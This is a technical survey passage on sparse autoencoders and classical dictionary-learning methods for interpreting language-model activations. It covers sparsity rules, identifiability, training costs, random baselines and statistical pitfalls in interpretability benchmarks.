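K-SVD has to run a new search for every activation. A sparse autoencoder trains a function, the encoder, to predict the coefficients in one pass. In the basic version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d z + b

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are learned offsets. The columns of W_d are the dictionary. Each latent has a row of Wₑ that measures it and a column of W_d that writes it back, so it has separate reading and writing vectors, as an ICA component does. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss

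‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the coefficients, and a larger λ gives a sparser code. The number of active latents is a more direct measure of sparsity, but gradient descent can't use it as a penalty because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, lowering a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the same number of latents active.

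Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every dictionary column halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code any sparser. Barez and colleagues explain that SAEs usually keep the columns at length 1 to prevent this.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an activation equals one dictionary column exactly, so the correct coefficient is 1. The loss for a coefficient z is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9 instead of 1.

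Many latents also stop activating during training and never recover, because a latent that is always zero receives no gradient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly, which is close to the replacement rule in K-SVD. Gao and colleagues instead initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. Only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

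### Different ways to enforce sparsity

Most later versions change how the encoder decides which latents are active. The table shows the results of four of these rules on the same encoder outputs, for two tokens and four latents.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output before the rule | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0 |
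| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 2.5, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 1, 1, 2.2 and 0.05 | 3.0, 2.5, 0, 0.1 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps only the k largest latent values for each token. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) studied this rule, and Gao and colleagues later applied it to GPT-4. TopK needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids that source of shrinkage, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for λ. But every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the key word in a complicated argument.

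BatchTopK sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens. In the table, the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction at the same average sparsity, but does not directly test whether people can interpret the latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, because otherwise a token's active latents would depend on the other tokens in the batch.

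JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. In the table, the fourth latent stays active at 0.1 because its threshold is low, while the third is off at 2.0. The loss directly penalizes the number of active latents. This number has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximation called a straight-through estimator, whose bandwidth researchers have to tune. Gated SAEs also separate whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active, using one set of weights for each.

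Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, divide the dictionary into nested groups of increasing size. Each group has to rebuild the activation as well as it can on its own. This encourages broad concepts in the smaller groups and more specific ones in the features added in larger groups.

All these rules leave the researcher to choose the sparsity, either directly or through a penalty, and the choice affects which features are learned. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. In an artificial test with 8 of 40 features active at a time, *Position* (2025) found that a TopK SAE recovered the features best with k = 8. Nobody knows the right number of active features for a language model. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) disputes that one SAE design can suit every concept, because concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy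 and whether a linear boundary can separate them.

### From k-means to TopK

The TopK SAE and the older methods in this table all minimize the squared reconstruction error with a limit on the number of active components.

| Method | Components per token | Coefficients | How to find the coefficients | How to update the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | Always 1 | Choose the nearest centre | Average each group |
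| K-SVD | Up to k | Positive or negative | Run a search for each token | SVD, one component at a time |
| TopK SAE | Up to k | Positive in practice | Apply the trained encoder once | Gradient descent, all components together |

Whether coefficients can be negative is a matter of convention, and *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein) describes a version of K-SVD without negative coefficients. The choice does affect the size of the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs often learn pairs of latents that point in opposite directions, where one component with a signed coefficient would be enough.

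The encoder matters more. Nelson and colleagues argue that a linear map followed by a simple cutoff is too weak to reproduce the usual solutions to the sparse coding problem. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues compared such encoders with one that performs the steps of matching pursuit, which subtracts what the latents chosen so far reconstruct before choosing the next. On images of handwritten digits, they found that the simpler encoders work best when the features are nearly perpendicular.

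### Three directions in a plane

The three colours from the earlier discussion of superposition make a good test case, because they put more concepts than dimensions into the smallest possible space. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.866), c = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose first that every token contains exactly one of the concepts, at strength 1, and that all three are equally common. The activations then fall on just three points: a, b and c.

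PCA finds no preferred direction in these data, because the variance is 0.5 in every direction of the plane. ICA can return only two components, and they must be perpendicular because whitening doesn't change the angles here. At most one of them can therefore lie along a concept. Kurtosis can't determine which perpendicular pair to choose, because the excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction.

With a good initialization, k-means with three centres finds a, b and c exactly, and K-SVD with one component per token finds them up to sign. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can also find them with a very simple encoder, because each token has its largest inner product with the direction of its own concept.

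Semi-NMF with three components can also rebuild the data perfectly from a, b and c. But if all three were rotated together by any angle, they could still rebuild every point in the plane with non-negative coefficients. The rotated components would usually need two coefficients per token instead of one, but plain semi-NMF doesn't penalize that. Sparsity therefore identifies the true directions in this first data set.

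Now suppose every token contains two of the concepts, each at strength 1. Since the three vectors add up to zero, a + b = −c, a + c = −b and b + c = −a. The activations again fall on three points, now −a, −b and −c.

The true dictionary needs two components for each of these tokens, while a dictionary made of −a, −b and −c needs only one. The sparsest exact solution is therefore wrong, and it also has a lower L1 penalty because its coefficients add up to 1 instead of 2. K-means returns the same three wrong directions. K-SVD with one component per token may find the right directions up to sign, but it then represents a token containing a and b as −1 times c, the only concept the token lacks.

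When each token can use two components, the fit no longer favors the wrong dictionary, but it doesn't favor the right one either. Any three directions 120 degrees apart, however they are rotated, can reconstruct every point in the plane with two non-negative coefficients, so an exact fit no longer identifies the right dictionary.

A better algorithm could not solve this, because a model with the three opposite concepts, one per token, would produce exactly the same activations. The researcher needs other evidence, such as an intervention or tokens in which a concept appears alone. Adding those tokens may still not be enough, because the single concepts and the pairs would together produce six points. A dictionary with six components could then give each point its own component, including the points for pairs. In the extreme case, which Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide SAE with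 k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly and reveal no structure.

The same can happen with harmful requests and refusals. If the two almost always occur together in the training data, one latent for the combination gives a sparser code than separate latents.

With the same three directions, a one-pass encoder can miss a concept that is present. Suppose a token contains concept a at strength 2 and concept b at strength 1. The inner products with a, b and c are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so an encoder that uses the three directions as its reading vectors would not detect b. Training can't fully repair this when the strengths and pairings vary. To measure a correctly whichever other concept is present, the reading vector for a would have to be perpendicular to both b and c, and the only such vector in the plane is zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit, limited to positive coefficients, selects a,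 then b, and recovers the correct strengths, 2 and 1.

### How many active components are safe?

A language model has thousands of dimensions rather than two, which leaves much more room for distinct directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) uses a measure from sparse coding theory called the spark, which is the smallest number of components that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact codes with at most k components. For the three directions in the plane, the spark is 3, so codes are unique for k = 1 but not for k = 2. For example, if coefficients can be negative, a can also be written as −b − c.

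The spark is impractical to compute for a large dictionary. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, use a stricter condition based on coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different components. The code is unique, and orthogonal matching pursuit can recover it, if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For the three directions, μ is 0.5, so k must again be 1. Google's Gemma 2 2B has activations with 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary of 16,384 components in that space has a coherence of at least about 0.019. Even a dictionary that reached this minimum would guarantee unique codes only for up to 26 active components.

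Codes with more active components can still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But researchers commonly use 40, 80 or more active components, and learned dictionaries are far from ideal. Valentin and colleagues found that some components in their dictionaries were almost identical to others, especially at low k. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different components. So when a latent activates on a token, researchers can't assume that every good decomposition would include that latent.

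### Why researchers chose autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning methods, then chose the SAE partly because it scales to large datasets. They trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. By comparison, Aharon and colleagues had tested K-SVD on 11,000 image patches of 64 pixels each.

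They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", because a good search can recover a feature from an activation even if the model cannot read it there. An SAE encoder is much like the first half of an MLP layer, so it should recover roughly what the model can use.

In the last example from the plane, matching pursuit recovered concept b and the simple encoder missed it. By this argument, missing it could be an advantage, because a neuron with the same weights would miss it too. But a model can combine many neurons over several layers, so the whole model may be able to detect concepts that a single ReLU misses.

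The scale objection was reasonable in 2023. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, did fit sparse codes to language-model activations with an iterative solver, but mostly on small models such as compact versions of BERT. Valentin and colleagues have since shown that much of K-SVD's cost came from how people implemented it. Their version, DB-KSVD, makes four main changes:

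- It calculates the inner products between all components, and between components and activations, before the search starts. Each step of matching pursuit then needs only a lookup, a search for the maximum and a vector addition.
- It updates a group of components at once, one per processor thread, and shares the results before starting the next group. This is a compromise between the slow sequential method and the less accurate parallel one.
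- It computes only the leading direction of the remainders instead of a full SVD, using a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of activations.
- It uses a new batch of 65,536 activations in each round, so the whole data set never has to fit in memory.

DB-KSVD took about 8 minutes to fit 4,096 components with k = 20 to 2.6 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, on a large cloud machine without a GPU. Valentin and colleagues estimate from timings on a smaller problem that a straightforward K-SVD program would have taken more than 30 days. With k = 80 and the same number of components, each DB-KSVD batch took about 60 times as long as with k = 20. The dictionaries DB-KSVD produced were competitive with SAEs on a standard benchmark.

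This answers the scale objection only in part. The data set was about 3,000 times smaller than the one Bricken and colleagues used. Valentin and colleagues saw no further improvement on their quick quality measures from more data, but rare features may barely affect those measures. They also cite a theoretical result that, under simplified assumptions, the number of samples needed grows at least with the square of the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large would need at least sixteen times the data.

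A faster algorithm doesn't address the worry that the search may be too strong. The similar benchmark results suggest that a better search made little difference for the concepts tested. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses a component that only a strong search can detect.

### What the training costs

Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models are a well-documented example of SAE training at scale. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the 2B and 9B models and on some layers of the 27B model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting the versions with different sparsity. They trained each SAE with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, each SAE with about a million latents on 16 billion, and each of the rest on 8 billion.

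The whole project used more than 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for saved activations. Storing 8 billion activations from one location in the 9B model takes about 100 tebibytes, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that this was cheaper than running the model again for every SAE.

Liu and Han fitted ICA with one million activations per layer, 4,000 to 16,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. For Gemma 2 2B, these activations take up about 9 gigabytes per layer and fit on an ordinary laptop. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Gemma Scope covers several locations, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, while a researcher with one question might need only one SAE. But even one SAE of the smallest size was trained on 4 billion tokens.

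A larger dictionary takes more compute to train because each step updates more weights and training takes more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.6 or 0.65. At that rate, ten times as many latents would need about four times as many tokens and about 40 times as much compute. They trained their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens.

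The extra data mainly provides more examples of rare concepts. A concept that occurs on one token in a million appears about once in Liu and Han's sample, two or three times in the sample for DB-KSVD, and about 4,000 times in the 4 billion tokens used to train the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. No algorithm can learn a reliable direction from one example. The case for using billions of activations is much weaker for a concept that occurs on one token in a thousand, because a million activations already contain about 1,000 examples of it.

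Researchers who want to use an SAE often don't have to train one. Anyone can download Gemma Scope, and Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). There are similar collections for Llama and Qwen models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 GPUs to train SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but they covered only some layers of the 8B model. Training cost matters most for a model that no collection covers, such as a new release or a company's own fine-tuned version. ICA or DB-KSVD could give a researcher a first dictionary for such a model on the same day.

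## Checking that a fit found more than chance would

All the methods described so far return a full dictionary even when the data has no structure to find. Given pure noise, PCA still ranks directions by variance, and k-means still divides the points into clusters. Before interpreting a component, a researcher needs to know how well the method would have scored without finding anything real. Researchers need this baseline when they measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, how well its components score on benchmarks, and how well the best component detects a chosen concept.

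### Reconstruction from a single cluster

The usual measure of reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

High explained variance may not be good evidence that activations are sparse sums of features. SAEs often explain more than 90 per cent of the variance with a few dozen active latents. In an informal test, one researcher fitted k-means to the 512-dimensional activations of layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using as many centres as public SAEs for those layers have latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). K-means explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance with only one active component per token.

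The first version of this test was more favourable to k-means, scoring it at up to 90 per cent, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. Other researchers then found mistakes in the calculation, mainly that the k-means and SAE scores used different definitions of explained variance. After the correction, k-means was about level with basic SAEs and behind better ones. On a logarithmic plot, the k-means and SAE results fell roughly on one line, as expected if k-means were an SAE with one active latent. The researcher concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs. A repeat on GPT-2 with 3,072 centres gave about 87 per cent for k-means and 95 per cent for an SAE with 32 active latents.

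A score of 72 per cent is still far better than k-means could achieve on featureless data. Choosing one of 16,384 centres conveys 14 bits of information. If the activations were Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, information theory would limit the explained variance to 1 − 2^(−28/512), or 3.7 per cent. So the activations have a lot of structure, but it may be very simple. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a single direction can hold about 82 per cent of the variance, and a modest number of centres spaced along that direction would explain most of that variance.

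### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured that figure on different text from the k-means test. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often including the first. Early layers write these values, and later layers use them to direct attention to those tokens when there is nothing more useful to attend to. In GPT-2, only 1.4 per cent of tokens had these unusually long activations.

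These few tokens can dominate the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. A dictionary can then get an excellent score by rebuilding that one direction and doing poorly on everything else. If w is the first component's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

total = w × (fraction unexplained along the first component) + (1 − w) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere)

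SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989. The SAE left 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained, but this added only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total unexplained fraction. The reported score was therefore 99.96 per cent.

The definition of explained variance also matters more when there are massive activations. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean and a squared error of 100, while another has a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 50. Dividing the total error by the total distance gives an unexplained fraction of 1.5 per cent. Calculating the fraction for each token and then averaging gives 25.5 per cent.

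To compare PCA and SAEs without this distortion, Delisle and Tan measured the error outside the first principal component. They gave each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the next 64 principal components for every token. For each token, adaptive PCA chose the 64 components with the largest coefficients, as a sparse method would. The SAE was a TopK model with four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

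| Model | Variance in first component | Fixed PCA, unexplained | Adaptive PCA, unexplained | SAE, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The SAE was clearly better in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the difference would have looked much smaller on the conventional score, with fixed PCA explaining about 99.93 per cent of the variance and the SAE 99.96 per cent.

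Comparing the two versions of PCA helps explain the SAE's advantage. In Gemma-2-9B, selecting components separately for each token reduced PCA's unexplained fraction from 0.52 to 0.44. The remaining 70 per cent or so of the SAE's improvement came from replacing 3,584 perpendicular directions with 14,336 learned ones. PCA therefore reconstructs activations much less accurately than an SAE with the same number of active components. But a larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier even if its directions are meaningless, so this result can't show that the SAE found real features.

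Massive activations can also make the wrong components look important. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild an activation of length 1 along the first principal component. It can do this exactly with one latent that points in that direction, or with two latents that each point 80 degrees away from it, on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favor the first solution as long as the SAE has latents to spare. If one of the two latents is deleted, the sideways part of the other no longer cancels, and the squared error is 8.3, compared with 1 if both are deleted. A researcher who ranks latents by the error from deleting them one at a time would put this pair near the top.

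This happened when Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points. They ranked the latents by how much deleting each one raised the model's prediction error. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction. The penalty works because it grows with the total coefficient, which is 1 for the single aligned latent and 5.8 for the pair at 80 degrees.

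A simpler remedy is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched top-50 latents from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Normalizing the activations also makes the scores less misleading. For OpenAI's public GPT-2 SAEs, which normalize each activation, the unexplained fraction outside the first component is 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction in the original space, but only 1.03 times in the normalized space. This is another reason to divide activations by their length, as Liu and Han did to make ICA converge.

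### Can an SAE find features that are known to exist?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers build artificial data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active, matching the data.

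In the easier version, where every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

TopK's success shows that the true features were recoverable, even though the other three SAEs settled on a different dictionary. The coherence condition from the previous section would not have guaranteed recovery. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the condition guarantees a unique code only when one component is active.

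The harder version made some features much rarer than others, as they probably are in language. The most common appeared in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

A dictionary can miss so many features and still score well because the common ones account for most of the variance. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all appearances. The rarest half account for less than 1 per cent, so missing them all would barely change the score. A safety-relevant concept that appears only occasionally could easily be in that half. PCA and k-means also favor common concepts, and a good reconstruction score is not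 evidence that an SAE avoids this weakness.

It is unclear how much these failures depend on the details of the test. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of its features are correlated, and some can appear only when a more general one is present. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the five SAE designs they trained on it, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same artificial model, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. Because the ranking is this sensitive to the set-up, the figure of 7 to 9 per cent is not a good estimate of what SAEs recover from real models.

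Both teams found that better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit improved reconstruction by exploiting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones. This supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that a search can be too strong. It is also a reason for caution about K-SVD, which uses the same kind of search, although neither team tested it.

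### SAEs with random parts

On a real model, researchers can compare a trained dictionary with one that had no opportunity to learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
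- With a frozen encoder, the directions used to read the activation stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

There were three benchmarks besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from text that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. For probing, a classifier used the latent that best separated examples of a known concept from other examples. The editing benchmark tested whether changing latents could alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts the same.

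The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The best restricted score was 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. These results suggest that random directions do nearly as well as learned ones, but the best restricted scores came from different versions. The table gives the results for each version of the BatchTopK SAE with an average of 160 active latents.

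| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

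The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and training can point that part in any perpendicular direction. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, whereas a typical random vector in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an arbitrary feature has essentially no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting vector, but a latent can detect or edit a concept without matching its direction so closely.

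The editing score also gives about 0.5 to an edit that does nothing. It averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and such an edit fails the first part but passes the second. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The close editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence on whether random directions are as good as learned ones.

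Chanin (2026) ran a stricter version of the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He made two altered copies of a public Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had all its weights randomized and a threshold that kept the average number of active latents about the same.

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
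|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard tasks | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing, larger set of tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fully random SAE scored well below the original on each of these benchmarks, so training produces something that chance does not. Shuffling the decoder left the probing and interpretability scores unchanged, because these benchmarks use only the latents' activation values. The SAE with a frozen decoder had a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score shows that a learned encoder can work with random decoder directions. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better test of chance for probing and interpretability. It scored 0.08 below the trained SAE when probing with one latent, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

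Chanin's results also show that 0.5 can be a misleading reference point. On the larger set of probing tasks, a score of 0.88 is 76 per cent of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, but only 53 per cent of the way from the 0.75 that a random SAE achieves. Any comparison between PCA and an SAE on such a benchmark needs the random-SAE baseline, or both methods will seem to have learned more than they did.

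Each classical method needs its own random baseline. For PCA, a natural choice is an equal number of random perpendicular directions. For ICA, it is a random rotation of the whitened activations, since the rotation is what ICA adds to PCA. For k-means, it is a set of randomly chosen activations used as centres. If the fitted components score no better than these baselines, the score comes from the data or the benchmark rather than the method.

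### Random models, repeated runs and swapped names

Another control randomizes the language model's weights and trains the SAE as usual. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) did this and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. An untrained model's activations still depend on the input tokens, so a latent can respond to a particular word or group of words. A component with a clear description may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

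*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high interpretability scores on a randomly initialized GPT-2, but the latents did not recur when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. Retraining is therefore a useful extra check, since an SAE can fail it even when its benchmark scores look good. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of latents had a strict one-to-one match after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

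A component that fails to recur when the fit is repeated is suspect, but recurrence alone is only weak evidence that a component is meaningful. PCA returns the same components every time, even in the earlier two-concept example, where neither component matched a concept.

Interpretability tests can also control for descriptions that would fit almost any text. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used a language model to name each feature, then tested whether the feature responded to passages written for that name. The control used passages written for a different feature's name. Random directions and ordinary neurons still scored 36 to 66 per cent on these mismatched passages because they are active on almost any text, while SAE features scored 2 to 4 per cent. The same control would be useful for PCA and ICA, whose components also have nonzero coefficients on nearly every token.

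### How good the best component looks by luck

A large dictionary also gives a researcher many chances to find a good match by accident. For example, a researcher might score every component on 20 prompts with some property and 20 without it, then keep the one with the highest AUROC. Choosing deception latents by their labels on a small data set carries the same risk.

The AUROC is the share of the 400 positive–negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher. If a component has nothing to do with the property, every ordering of the 40 scores is equally likely. The AUROC then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

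√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)] = √(41/4,800) ≈ 0.092

where m and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples. A single component chosen in advance would exceed 0.68 only about 2.5 per cent of the time. But the best of 200 independent components is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The best of 16,384 is about 4 standard deviations above it, which gives 0.87. These figures treat the AUROC as normally distributed. Its true distribution has slightly thinner tails, which lowers the second figure to about 0.85 and hardly changes the first.

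| Examples of each kind | Standard deviation | Best of 200 by luck | Best of 16,384 by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

With 20 examples of each kind, an SAE with 16,384 latents could appear to beat 200 PCA components by about 0.1 even if both dictionaries were useless. With 2,000 examples, this apparent advantage almost disappears.

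The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no two examples have the same score. SAE latents break both assumptions. Many latents respond to similar text, so 16,384 latents offer fewer than 16,384 independent chances of a high AUROC. Most latents are also zero on most examples, which produces ties. A latent that is active on only two of the 40 examples can reach an AUROC of at most 0.55, even if both are positive. The best AUROC expected by chance is therefore probably lower than 0.87 for a typical SAE. Ties are rare for PCA and ICA, but the sign of a component is arbitrary. If the researcher can choose the sign after seeing the labels, 200 components offer 400 chances, and the best AUROC expected by chance rises to about 0.77.

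Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole selection many times avoids these assumptions. The best scores from the shuffled runs show how high scores can get by chance with these particular components and examples, given their ties and correlations.

The simplest remedy is to choose the component on one set of examples and test it on another. Only one component is tested on the second set, so the size of the dictionary no longer matters. If a component that scored 0.87 during selection is useless, its expected score on new examples is 0.5. With 20 new examples of each kind, a score of 0.85 would be nearly four standard deviations above that, while 0.6 would be very weak evidence that the component works. The new examples should preferably come from a different source. If punctuation alone separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, as Llorente-Saguer found with AdvBench and Alpaca,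 a component that only detects punctuation will pass a test on more prompts from the same collections.

A random direction can also align with a real concept by chance, and testing on held-out data does not correct for this. In 2,304 dimensions, the best aligned of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given concept direction. If positive and negative examples are 10 standard deviations apart along the concept direction, and the spread within each group is the same in every direction, they are 0.9 standard deviations apart along the random one. This gives an AUROC of about 0.74 on both old and new examples. The random direction does detect the concept, but finding it required no training. Measuring how much the fitting contributed therefore requires a comparison with a random dictionary of the same size, whose components are selected and tested in the same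 way.

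## Testing whether components match human concepts

A dictionary can beat every random baseline and still contain components that people can't interpret. To check for this, researchers can start from a component and try to describe what activates it, or start from a concept and look for components that track it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) collected eight tests, including some of both kinds, and ran them on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Most later comparisons with classical methods have used tests from this suite.

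Four of these tests are easiest to follow with one concept as an example. AG News is a collection of news articles labelled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a dictionary has a component for World.

### Four tests on one news topic

Automatic interpretability scoring starts from a component. The researcher collects passages that activate it, marks the active tokens, and asks a language model what the passages have in common. If they are about summits, elections and wars, the answer might be "international politics". In SAEBench, a language model then receives this description and 14 new passages: two with the component's highest activations, two others that activate it, and ten chosen at random. It predicts which ones activate the component. If it picks three of the four active passages and none of the others, its accuracy is 13/14,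 or 0.93.

If the description is useless and the language model picks no passages, the score is still 10/14, or 0.71, provided that none of the random passages activates the component. A score near 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate. Even a component with a high score may not be useful. One that responds only to the word "minister" could score perfectly and still miss most World articles.

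K-sparse probing starts from the concept:

1. Run the model on labelled articles and average each component's coefficient over the tokens of each article.
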